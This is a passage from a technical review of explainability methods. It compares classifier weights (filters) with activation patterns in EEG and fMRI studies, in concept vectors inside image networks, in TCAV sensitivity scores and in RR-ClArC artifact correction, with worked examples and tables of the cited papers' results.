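Haufe and colleagues arranged the 64 channels of their simulation in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared as two blobs of opposite sign in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the classes appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped with the signal only in the upper left. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, the distractor 60 percent and random correlated noise 30 percent. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations, each with a new noise covariance matrix, and compared several maps with the signal's true pattern.

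The previous section gave some of the resulting correlations. A correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's mean, so it also corresponds to an angle:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 | 64° |
| Logistic regression weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 | 49° |
| Logistic regression weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 | 41° |
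| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 | 30° |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 | 8° to 16° |
| Patterns computed from the three sets of weights | 0.96 to 0.99 | 8° to 16° |

(The text credits the 0.44 to ordinary least squares, but the only unpenalised classifier in the experiment is a logistic regression.)

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights varied so little between datasets that a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. Testing weights for significance therefore doesn't protect against mistaking large weights for evidence of signal.

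The channel-by-channel correlations missed much of the signal in the upper left corner. The signal was as strong there as in the lower left, but the distractor added variance, which lowers a correlation without changing the covariance. Haufe and colleagues suggest using correlations to make a large artifact less prominent, but this may also make the signal less prominent wherever the two overlap.

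The filters varied much more across the 100 datasets than the patterns did. Haufe and colleagues attribute this to the noise covariance, which they changed for each dataset. They also report, without giving figures, that recordings of one person from a single session often produce considerably different filters but relatively stable patterns. They conclude that averaging patterns is easier to justify than averaging filters.

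The simulation favored the pattern in some ways. The signal and distractor were independent and added together, as the forward model assumes, and the distractor was strong and overlapped part of the signal. The angles of 41 to 64 degrees come from those conditions.

### Scalp maps that a single source can explain

Nobody knows the true pattern of a brain process in a real EEG, but physics limits what it can look like. A small patch of active tissue acts roughly like an electric dipole, and the head blurs its potential on the way to the electrodes. A map of how one such source appears on the scalp should therefore be smooth, and a single dipole in a head model should reproduce it.

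Haufe and colleagues tested this with a five-minute recording from 59 electrodes of a person relaxing with closed eyes in a parked car. They extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm, the oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second prominent at rest. For each component, they looked for the single dipole that best explained the pattern and the one that best explained the filter. The correlation between each dipole's potential and the map it was fitted to was 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

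The patterns gave plausible locations for the sources, with two in the motor areas and three towards the back of the head, where the visual system produces alpha rhythms. The filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, even for the three sources at the back. The dipoles that best fit the filters lay at the very surface of the brain, and Haufe and colleagues say they would have fallen in the skull or skin if the search had extended that far.

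This is strong evidence that the filters were not maps of brain sources, but it comes from one person and doesn't give the angle between a filter and the true pattern. The filters were also not classifier weights, because they came from a method that looks for a rhythm without using labels, though the same theory applies to them.

The filters did better in another recording, where they would have led a reader to the right place, time and frequency. Haufe and colleagues analysed fMRI and electrode measurements taken at the same time in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. They chose a filter for each kind of measurement so that the two outputs correlated as strongly as possible. The fMRI filter had large weights around the electrode. The electrode filter had its largest weights on fast oscillations about 5 seconds before the blood-flow response, as earlier research would predict.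 The patterns had the same peaks but were smoother and easier to interpret.

### Signals planted in a resting brain

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples were special cases with a weak signal. They wanted to see what happens with real noise and a range of signal strengths.

They used recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, who rested for five minutes with closed eyes. Of the 64 electrodes, 38 gave usable data. They divided the recording into short trials and randomly assigned each to condition A or B, as if the patient had been looking at two kinds of picture. They then added an artificial one-second response to some of the channels in the condition A trials. This gave them 60 trials with a known signal and 56 without, all with real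 brain activity as noise.

They varied the strength of the response from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trial, and the number of channels with a response from 2 to 38. For each of the 285 combinations, they trained a support vector machine and a sparse form of multiple kernel learning (MKL), which weights whole channels and can drop some of them entirely. They compared the weights with the planted signal at every time point, and also averaged over time to get one value per channel:

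| Classifier | Cosine similarity, every time point | Cosine similarity, one value per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Sparse MKL | 0.58 | 0.72 |

(They call these values cosine distances but treat higher ones as better matches, so they are evidently similarities.)

Channels without a signal received high ranks only when the signal was weak, and even then they rarely reached the top ten. MKL produced fewer of these false positives than the support vector machine. Testing each channel separately for a difference between the conditions also produced false positives, but when the signal strength was above 4. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the difference between conditions, but they admit that it's hard to know whether this holds for a given dataset.

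Their similarities are less reassuring than this conclusion. A value of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of 49 degrees, which is within the range of the penalised weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulation. The per-channel values are higher, but those for the support vector machine are computed from the absolute values of the weights, so a weight with the wrong sign counts as a match. The per-channel values also have a high baseline. If the planted response were equally strong in every channel that received it, a map with the same value for all 38 channels would have an average similarity of 0.69 over the tested numbers of channels, only slightly below the 0.72 for MKL.

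The finding about the top ten also depends on how many channels contain the signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this kind, typically 2 to 20 percent of channels respond to a given condition. At that rate, at most seven of the 38 channels would contain the signal, so a list of the ten largest support vector machine weights would include at least three channels without it.

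Their finding that strong signals reduce false positives is still informative, and the geometry of the support vector machine helps to explain it. If the two clouds of training examples don't overlap, the weights point along the shortest line between their edges. When the clouds are far apart compared with their width, this line is almost parallel to the pattern, which is the line between their centres. If the leaning clouds from the first section had sharp edges two standard deviations from the centre in every direction, the weights of the support vector machine would be about 30 degrees from the signal with centres 6 apart, and about 10 degrees with centres 20 apart. The weights of linear discriminant analysis would be 39 degrees from the signal at any distance, because a stronger signal lengthens the difference between the class means without changing its direction.

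### Data with built-in suppressors

An accurate classifier's weights can stray from the pattern even when the signal is strong, as Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) show in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They reused the 8 by 8 grid with its overlapping blobs and raised the signal's share of the data from 0 to 8 percent, dividing the rest equally between distractor and noise. They generated 100 datasets and trained unpenalised logistic regressions on 800 examples from each. At 8 percent, the classifiers were almost always right on new examples.

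Each map's score was the AUC for separating pixels with signal from pixels without, using the absolute values of the map. The patterns scored close to perfect at 8 percent, while the weights were still substantial in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. With no signal, both maps scored at chance, as expected.

Wilming and colleagues then removed the signal from the lower left corner, so the distractor covered all of the remaining signal. The classifiers were only slightly less accurate, but they had to rely more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor. For methods prone to highlighting suppressors, a significantly smaller share of the highest-ranked pixels was truly informative.

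These classifiers were accurate because they had learned to cancel the distractor. In Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's data, the signal was strong in each channel that contained it, so a classifier could be accurate without cancelling much. Their classifiers also had only 116 trials from which to learn how 38 channels, each with 1,001 time points, vary together. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier depends on cancelling a distractor.

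In the grid experiment, Wilming and colleagues compared several methods designed for neural networks on single images. The two pattern-based methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did best, followed by the weights. But the pattern-based maps looked almost the same for every image, even for images they barely resembled.

Researchers who don't know the signal often test a map by removing the features it ranks highest, as Kindermans and colleagues did by blanking out image patches. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues show that such tests also treat suppressors as important. Their formula covers two channels, with a class signal of 1 or −1 in the first. If the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, setting the first channel's weight to zero raises the mean squared error by 1.02, and setting the suppressor's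 weight to zero raises it by 0.25. A map that gives the suppressor no importance would therefore score lower on such a test. This may partly explain why the weights outperformed the single linear pattern in Kindermans and colleagues' test.

### Problems that are not linear

All these datasets suit a linear classifier, but *XAI-TRIS*, a set of test images with known signals, includes some problems that don't. Each image contains one or two Tetris pieces on a noisy background, and the classifier must identify the class from their shapes or brightness. Some versions smooth the background noise so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. According to *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), this smoothing turns pixels outside a piece into suppressors, because a classifier can use them to estimate and subtract the background inside the piece. Unlike in the grid with two blobs, experimenters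 can't set the strength of the suppression exactly.

A nonlinear classifier has no single weight vector. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) therefore fit a linear model to the classifier's output around one image and convert that model's weights into a pattern. Their method, PatternLocal, uses the covariance formula but gives more influence to training images that resemble that image.

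They illustrate it with two signals and a distractor:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂. Both classes have the same mean, so the class mean difference is zero and logistic regression cannot separate them. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which cancels the distractor in both channels. At a point where s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is proportional to (1, 0, −1), so the suppressor x₃ has as much weight as x₁. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate that PatternLocal gives x₃ an entry of exactly zero.

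Their calculation assumes that the channels vary together in the same way near the point as in the whole dataset, which holds only if "near" covers most of the data. In a small round neighbourhood, all channels vary about equally and almost independently, so the pattern points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Suppose all three sources have a variance of 1 and the influence of other examples falls off with distance as a normal curve. The pattern's entry for x₃ is −0.4 times its entry for x₁ if the curve has a standard deviation of 1, and −0.98 times if the standard deviation is 0.1. A method for nonlinear classifiers therefore has to trade off explaining one input against removing suppressors.

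Gjølbye and colleagues scored each map of the Tetris images by how far its importance would have to move to match the known shapes. In the nonlinear problems, PatternLocal generally beat ten alternatives, including the local weights it started from. The exception was the problem in which the pieces also move and rotate. With smoothed noise, PatternLocal still beat the other explanation methods there, but two simple edge detectors that don't use the classifier did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the pieces' sharp outlines. On brain scans with artificial lesions, they show examples in which the edge detectors fail and PatternLocal follows the lesions more closely than the local weights do.

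They had tuned the settings of every method by comparing its maps with the known shapes on separate images, which isn't possible when the signal is unknown. They also warn that the method needs training images in which the same position has a similar meaning across images, as in standardised medical scans. The covariance of a pixel with the output is hard to interpret if the object's position changes from image to image.

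### When the angle is large or small

The formula for two channels shows what determines the size of the angle. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ in the signal channel and s₂ in the suppressor, with correlation c, the angle between filter and signal has the tangent |c| × s₁/s₂:

| Correlation of the noise | s₁/s₂ = 1/3 | s₁/s₂ = 1 | s₁/s₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4° | 11° | 31° |
| 0.5 | 9° | 27° | 56° |
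| 0.8 | 15° | 39° | 67° |

The angle is therefore largest when the suppressor varies little but shares its variation with a noisy signal channel. The angle is a poor measure of how useful the suppressor is, because the filter removes a fraction c² of the noise variance regardless of the standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1 and s₁ twenty times s₂, the filter is 63 degrees from the signal, the same angle as in Haufe and colleagues' example, but it removes only 1 percent of the noise variance.

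An angle of this kind is easy to reduce. Dividing each channel by the standard deviation of its noise reduces it to 6 degrees. If s₁ is 1, a ridge penalty of 0.1 reduces it to 3 degrees with almost no loss of accuracy. But in Haufe and colleagues' grid, where the distractor was strong and cancelling it was worthwhile, a carefully tuned ridge penalty still left an angle of 41 degrees.

With more than two channels, the angle depends on the whole covariance matrix, but there is an upper limit. Let κ be the noise variance in the direction where it is largest, divided by the variance in the direction where it is smallest. A standard result for covariance matrices gives the largest possible angle θ between the LDA weights and the pattern:

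sin θ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

The limit is 19 degrees for κ = 2, 55 degrees for κ = 10 and 79 degrees for κ = 100. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, κ is about 20 and the limit is 65 degrees, so their angle of 63 degrees is close to the largest possible for noise of that shape. The angle is largest when the signal lies near the direction of the strongest noise but extends slightly into the direction of the weakest. If the signal lies exactly along either direction, the angle is zero however large κ is.

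## What counts as the true concept direction inside a network

In a simulation, researchers know the signal's pattern because they put the signal into the data themselves, but a trained network learns its own direction for a concept such as a timestamp or a beak. Pahde and colleagues therefore added concepts to images and took the resulting change in activation as the true direction. Patterns were closer to this direction than filters were at every layer of the network they examined most closely. But when the concept is inserted at random, the average of these changes is a class mean difference, so the comparison favors patterns.

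### Editing one image at a time

Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they controlled the concept. They wrote a timestamp onto 1 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They brightened 20 percent of the images from one age group in a set of 12,611 hand radiographs sorted into five such groups. They also used the image generator FunnyBirds to draw ten classes of birds. A single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape or a pair of red wings, defines each class, and the other parts vary at random.

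After training networks on each dataset, they produced two versions of each test image, one with the concept and one without. For the birds, "without" meant swapping the defining part for another one. The ground-truth direction for image i is the difference between the two activations:

**d**ᵢ = **a**(image i with the concept) − **a**(image i without it)

The alignment of a concept vector **v** is its cosine similarity with **d**ᵢ, averaged over all images. A second metric, the AUC, measures how well each vector separates images with the concept from images without it.

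In VGG16, the pattern had significantly higher alignment than the weights of a support vector machine in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, but the weights had a higher AUC. The same trends appeared in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and when lasso, logistic or ridge regression replaced the support vector machine.

Pahde and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the largest entries in each vector. For the timestamp concept, the pattern's neurons responded to the timestamp, while some of the filter's responded to other things, which may have helped the filter cancel distractors.

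Rescaling the neurons before training brought the filters closer to the ground truth, but the pattern was still closer. For an unpenalised filter, dividing a neuron's activations by their maximum m multiplies its weight by m. Converting a step along the new weights back to the original units multiplies the entry by m again, so it ends up m² times the original weight. If the neurons were uncorrelated, multiplying each weight by the neuron's variance would give the pattern. m² is a rough substitute for that variance, which may explain the improvement. Rescaling single neurons doesn't account for the correlations between them, which may explain the remaining gap.

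This preprocessing hardly changed the pattern's alignment. The pattern scales with the neurons' activations, so converting it back to the original units restores its direction.

### A yardstick made of mean differences

The alignment score has a simple form. Rescale every **d**ᵢ to length one and call the average of the results **m**. The score of any vector **v** is then

alignment = |**m**| × (cosine similarity of **v** and **m**)

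where |**m**| is the length of **m**. The vector with the best possible score is **m** itself, an average of paired differences.

Now suppose someone adds a timestamp to randomly chosen images. Apart from the timestamps, the images with and without one differ only by chance. The pattern, which is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, therefore estimates the average of the **d**ᵢ, even if no image appears in both versions. With enough examples, the pattern must come close to the best possible score, whatever the network has learned.

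The mean difference can fall short only because it gives larger changes more weight, while **m** weights every image equally. If the timestamp changes half of the activations by (3, 0) and the other half by (0, 1), the mean difference is (1.5, 0.5) and **m** is (0.5, 0.5), which are 27 degrees apart. Such a gap arises only if large changes tend to point in different directions from small ones.

The formula also means that no vector can score above |**m**|. Suppose adding the timestamp changes half of the activations by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1). Then |**m**| is 0.71, so even the ideal vector (1, 0) scores only 0.71, and a vector 60 degrees away from it scores 0.35. A low score can mean that the concept changes different images' activations in different ways. The ratio between two vectors' scores doesn't depend on |**m**|, so it is a better guide to their directions than either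 score alone.

In two of the three datasets, only melanomas had timestamps and only one age group had brightened radiographs, so the insertion was random at most within a class. If the examples without a timestamp include other kinds of lesion, the mean difference also includes melanoma features that don't differ within the edited pairs, so the pattern loses part of its advantage.

The pattern vector could still have been a poor estimate of what happens when someone edits a single image, because it comes from a limited number of different images, but evidently it wasn't. This is useful in practice because most concept sets contain no pairs. The construction doesn't force the filters to score badly either. Their lower alignment at every layer suggests that the activations vary more in some directions than in others, since the two vectors would otherwise coincide. Some of the gap could also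 come from having too few examples to estimate the weights.

The AUC comparison has the opposite bias, because separating the two sets is exactly what a classifier learns to do.

An edit can also change more than the intended concept. Adding a timestamp covers the skin underneath it, and brightening a radiograph can wash out its palest parts. Swapping one beak for another removes the first and adds the second, so the ground-truth direction for a beak depends on which beaks replace it. Each **d**ᵢ is the total effect of a particular edit on a layer, so it matches the effect of the concept only to the extent that the edit isolates the concept.

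### What an intervention allows one to conclude

An older discussion in neuroimaging supports taking the effect of an edit as the true direction. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) found that the causal claims forward and backward models justify also depend on whether the experimental condition comes before or after the brain activity. For example, a sound played to a volunteer comes before the activity, and the experimenter can choose the sound at random, whereas a hand movement comes after the activity that prepares it, and the experimenter can't set it from outside.

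They call a feature relevant in a forward model if it depends on the condition when considered alone. It is relevant in a backward model if leaving it out makes the best possible prediction of the condition worse, even with all the other features available. Their rules are as follows:

| Forward model | Backward model | Condition comes first | Condition comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Not considered | Effect of the condition | Inconclusive |
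| Irrelevant | Not considered | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not considered | Relevant or irrelevant | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Relevant | Relevant | Effect of the condition | Inconclusive |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| Irrelevant | Relevant | Provides context | Provides context |

A backward model alone is inconclusive, partly because of suppressors like the heartbeat channel. Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say that such features "provide context". A backward model can also miss real effects. If the condition influences one feature, which in turn influences another, the second feature is an effect of the condition but adds no information about the condition once the first is known.

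Weichwald and colleagues illustrated the rules with EEG recordings from 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They computed the strength of the alpha rhythm in six brain sources from each recording. The strength in all six depended on the instruction, but a nonlinear classifier needed only two, one in the sensorimotor area and one in the visual area. Anyone who looked only at the classifier would have missed the other four. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that these four responded only indirectly to the instruction. This conclusion treats a lack of evidence that the sources were relevant as evidence that they were irrelevant, and one of the four only narrowly missed counting as relevant, with a p-value of 0.126 against a threshold of 0.10.

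Adding a timestamp to randomly chosen images puts a network in the first of the two situations. If a neuron's entry in the pattern is nonzero beyond sampling error, the timestamp changes that neuron's activation. The neuron's filter weight, zero or not, doesn't establish whether the timestamp affects it. A zero in the pattern is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the timestamp can change the spread of the neuron's activation without changing its mean. Weichwald and colleagues note that linear models detect only correlations, and that zero correlation rules out dependence if all variables are jointly normal.

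In photographs collected from the world, the concept isn't randomly assigned, so a nonzero entry in the pattern may come from something that tends to appear with the concept, as with beards and neckties. Labels taken from the network's own behaviour are a harder case. If someone compares a language model's activations on prompts it goes on to refuse with those on prompts it answers, the refusal comes after the activations. The pattern then shows which neurons vary with refusal, but some of them may have no influence on it.

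The rule about indirect effects doesn't apply within a single layer. In an earlier example, a signal raised two neurons by 1 and 0.5, and a noise correlation of 0.5 gave weights of (1, 0). The rule would imply that the signal reaches the second neuron only through the first, but neurons in the same layer of an ordinary image network don't feed into each other. The second weight is zero because the noise correlation happens to be exactly 0.5. Weichwald and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assumption. The rule makes more sense for their data because brain areas do influence each other. Applying it to a network would require features from several layers.

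### Objects and their surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested concept vectors on ordinary photographs, where objects appear in their usual surroundings. They trained concept vectors for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. Each training set had 50 photographs with the object and 50 without.

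Logistic regression separated the training photographs perfectly for all 148 objects. This is almost no evidence about the objects, because with more neurons than examples, a flat boundary can normally separate the examples however they are labeled, even at random. Perfect separation also barely constrains the direction of the weights, because adding any vector perpendicular to all 100 training activations leaves every training score unchanged. A layer with 10,000 neurons has at least 9,900 independent directions of this kind, and adding a long enough vector along one of them turns the weights almost 90 degrees while the classifier still separates the training photographs perfectly.

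Accuracy on new photographs, which averaged 81 percent, is better evidence that the layer contains information about the object. To test whether it is also evidence of the right direction, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected photographs without the object that the classifier had labelled as containing it. They trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from the original negatives. None of its training photographs contained the object, yet it recognised the object in new photographs with 74 percent accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two classifiers' weight vectors averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets.

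The similarity of 0.62 is partly a result of the procedure. The first classifier gave all the false positives high scores, so the weights of a classifier trained to find them will tend to point the same way. The accuracy of 74 percent is more informative, because it means that photographs without the object share features with photographs that contain it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call these features spurious correlations. The term fits the features for cars, which included roads and buildings. The features for dogs seem to have been those of living animals, and it is less clear that a direction for dogs should leave those out.

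They then proposed several measures of how well a vector represents its concept, and the filter did better than the pattern on all of them:

| Measure | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.829 | 0.804 |
| Accuracy after replacing the background | 0.551 | 0.535 |
| Share of positive contributions located on the object | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| Mean similarity between vectors of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.206 |
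| Robustness to replacing the background | 0.938 | 0.908 |
| Robustness to added noise | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| Robustness to removing colour | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| Robustness to mirroring the image | 0.989 | 0.983 |

The order was the same when each channel had a single weight for all positions in the image. Part of the pattern's disadvantage is real, since the mean difference for cars includes whatever usually appears with cars. With random backgrounds, though, both vectors were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Vectors trained to match object outlines did somewhat better, at 59 percent.

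These measures favour filters much as the edited pairs favour patterns. The first three use the vector as a detector. Robustness is 1 minus the average absolute cosine similarity between the vector and the change an alteration causes in the activations. It is therefore high for vectors perpendicular to irrelevant variation, and training a classifier favours such vectors. Suppose removing colour shifts the activations in the leaning clouds along (1, 1), the direction in which they vary most. The filter (1, −0.8) then has a robustness of 0.89, while the pattern (1, 0) has only 0.29, although it is the direction of the concept. A random vector in a layer with 10,000 numbers would average 0.99, higher than either vector's score for replaced backgrounds.

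Similarity between concept vectors is also an imperfect measure of misalignment. If a network represents sinks and toilets by overlapping directions, accurate vectors for them should overlap too, yet Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues regard high similarity as a likely sign of misalignment.

The number of examples also matters. The filter and the pattern were nearly identical on average with ten examples, but clearly different with 50. This is probably because a few activations in a very large space lie at similar distances from their common mean, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. A classifier with the widest margin then gives them all similar weight, which produces the mean difference. It needs more data to learn which variation to cancel. The filters became more accurate as the training sets grew to 250 examples of each kind, but the patterns did not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues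 recommend the pattern when examples are scarce and the classifier when they are plentiful.

A fairer test would compute the filter and the pattern from unedited photographs and compare each with the effect of an edit. The pattern would have no guaranteed advantage, because the photographs would contain features that usually appear with the concept, and the edits would leave those features unchanged. Pahde and colleagues had the material for such a test. They cut real band-aids out of some skin photographs, pasted them onto others and computed the change in activation, but they used these pairs to check whether a corrected network still relied on band-aids.

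## Effects on sensitivity tests, localization and model correction

How much the choice between filter and pattern matters depends on how people use the vector. The TCAV score, for example, depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and nearly all the signs may be correct even when the vector is 40 degrees from the concept. Pahde and colleagues tested how this choice affects sensitivity scores and attempts to stop a network from using an artifact.

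### A concept the network ignores

They began with a toy network whose true sensitivity they knew. It has two inputs and separates class A from class B with the weights (1, −1), so its output is x₁ − x₂. Some examples of class A contain a concept that adds (1, 1). This raises both inputs equally and leaves the output unchanged, so the true sensitivity is

(1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0

They then fitted a filter and a pattern to class A examples with and without the concept, and repeated this while rotating a distractor.

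Suppose each input has independent noise with variance 0.1 and the distractor has variance 1, as in the earlier example with a rotated distractor. If the distractor affects only the first input, the noise variances are 1.1 and 0.1, with no covariance. The filter divides each entry of the mean difference by the matching variance, which gives (1/1.1, 1/0.1), a vector proportional to (1, 11). It relies almost entirely on the second input, where the concept is easier to detect. Rescaled to length one, it gives a sensitivity of −0.91. If the distractor affects only the second input, the filter is proportional to (11, 1) and the sensitivity is +0.91, although the network's output does not depend on the concept in either case.

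| Angle of the distractor to the concept, measured towards (1, −1) | Sensitivity with the filter | Sensitivity with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.18 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.91 | 0 |
| 75° | −0.33 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | +0.91 | 0 |
| 165° | +1.18 | 0 |

The largest possible sensitivity for a vector of length one is 1.41, so at 15 degrees the filter makes an irrelevant concept look like one of those the network is most sensitive to.

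The effect on the TCAV score is even larger. The toy network is linear, so its gradient is (1, −1) for every example and all the sensitivities have the same sign. Any misalignment therefore produces a score of exactly 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. This also applies to the pattern, because sampling error leaves it with a tiny nonzero sensitivity. Across new samples of examples with and without the concept, the sign of this error varies and the pattern's scores average about 0.5, while the filter's scores stay at the same extreme.

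Kim and colleagues' significance test replaces only the random examples and keeps the concept examples, so part of the sampling error is the same in every run. In this linear network, even the pattern's tiny sensitivity would usually test as significant. A better vector can't fix this, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity. The smooth count in *α-TCAV* would help, since a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half.

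### A concept the network must use

Pahde and colleagues used the artificial birds from the previous section to look for the opposite error, a low score for a concept that matters. Only one part defines each class, so a network that classifies the birds well must use that part. For each class, they computed the part's TCAV score and measured the score's distance from 0.5, which indicates no influence. The largest possible distance, also 0.5, means that the sensitivity has the same sign for every image of the class.

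At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern reached an average distance of 0.5 over the ten classes, while the filters stayed below 0.5. In ResNet18, the pattern and all four kinds of filter reached 0.5. An error in the filter's direction can therefore change a TCAV score in a trained network, but doesn't always.

The distance ignores whether the influence is positive or negative, so a filter that gave every image of a class the wrong sign would also reach 0.5. In one of Pahde and colleagues' examples from VGG16, the filter's sensitivity was wrongly negative for a wing that defines the class. Such errors may therefore have inflated the filters' average distance.

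The test also includes only concepts that define a class. A vector that pointed along the gradient would reach 0.5 for every class without representing any part of a bird. A stricter test would add parts that define no class, such as tails and feet, and check that their scores stay near 0.5.

### Locating a concept in an image

The sensitivity is a sum over every entry of a layer's activation, and most of those entries correspond to parts of the image where the concept is absent. To see which parts contribute to the sensitivity, Pahde and colleagues multiply the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and plot the products at their positions in the image instead of adding them up. They call the result a concept-sensitivity map.

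In Pahde and colleagues' examples from VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern's maps are positive on the beak or wing, while the filter's maps contain scattered positive and negative values. When a map is summed, this noise can outweigh the concept. Suppose a wing covers 4 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 grid and contributes 1 at each of them, while noise contributes −0.1 on average at the other 45. The total is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, although the wing itself raises the class score. Pahde and colleagues attribute the wrong sign for the wing in VGG16 to this effect.

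In ResNet18, the maps for both the pattern and the filter are positive at all 49 positions. Noise then has less effect on the sum, which helps to explain why every vector reached the maximum TCAV score in this network. A correct TCAV score therefore doesn't imply that the vector can locate the concept. The maps may be poor because, near its output, ResNet18 averages each channel over all positions, which tends to give every position a similar gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because EfficientNet-B0 has a similar averaging step and its pattern maps are much sharper.

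These maps are examples for three concepts. Every part is annotated in the bird images, so Pahde and colleagues could have measured what share of each map falls on the right part, but they don't report this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured localization on ordinary photographs, and the filter did slightly better than the pattern. They used the vectors to detect objects, not to test sensitivity, so their result doesn't contradict the bird maps. Neither result shows how well a pattern locates the concepts that a network uses in ordinary photographs.

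Pahde and colleagues found that the neurons with the largest entries in the timestamp's pattern responded to timestamps, but that for all four kinds of filter, some of the neurons with the largest entries did not. They judged each neuron by the image regions in which it was most relevant to the network's output.

These pictures are hard to interpret because the choice of neurons depends on the scale of their activations. Scaling up a neuron's activations makes its entry in the pattern larger and its weight in an unpenalised filter smaller. The pattern's top neurons therefore tend to have large activations, while the filter's tend to have small ones.

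### How RR-ClArC removes a shortcut

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) starts with a network that already relies on an artifact and trains it further with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_class + λ(**g** · **h**)²

L_class is the usual classification loss, **g** is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, **h** is the artifact's concept vector, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The term in brackets is the concept sensitivity, so the penalty is zero when a small step along **h** no longer changes the output.

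For networks with several classes, Delzer and Bender describe a version that multiplies each class's output by a weight and takes the gradient of the sum. A weight of zero exempts a class, which is useful if a feature is an artifact for one class but valid evidence for another. The other weights can be set randomly to 1 or −1. The products of different classes' sensitivities then cancel on average, leaving the sum of the squared sensitivities. With fixed weights of 1, a positive sensitivity for one class could offset a negative one for another.

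If **h** is the filter, the penalty can reach zero while the network still relies on the artifact. In the leaning clouds, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −0.8). Suppose a linear output has the gradient (2, 1), so its sensitivity to the concept is 2. Training on the penalty alone moves the gradient along **h** until the two are perpendicular. Using the pattern as **h** brings the gradient to (0, 1) and the sensitivity to zero, whereas using the filter brings the gradient to (1.27, 1.59) and leaves almost two thirds of the sensitivity.

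If the gradient initially points exactly along the concept, the share that remains is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the concept and **h**. This share is 39 percent at 39 degrees and 75 percent at 60 degrees. The classification loss may then increase it, because the artifact still helps predict the labels in the training data.

### Correcting three networks

Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 for three artifacts: added brightness in the hand radiographs, and added timestamps and real band-aids in the skin photographs. They trained each network for ten more epochs at a tenth of its original learning rate and chose λ on a validation set.

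They measured accuracy on clean test images and on a biased test set with the artifact in every image. For band-aids, the artifacts were the pasted ones from the previous section. A network that ignores the artifact should be about equally accurate on both sets.

The table compares the pattern with the filter, out of four, that had the highest accuracy on the biased set. Where filters tied, the table shows the one with the higher clean accuracy.

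| Network and artifact | Biased: uncorrected | Biased: best filter | Biased: pattern | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: same filter | Clean: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| VGG16, band-aid | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
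| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

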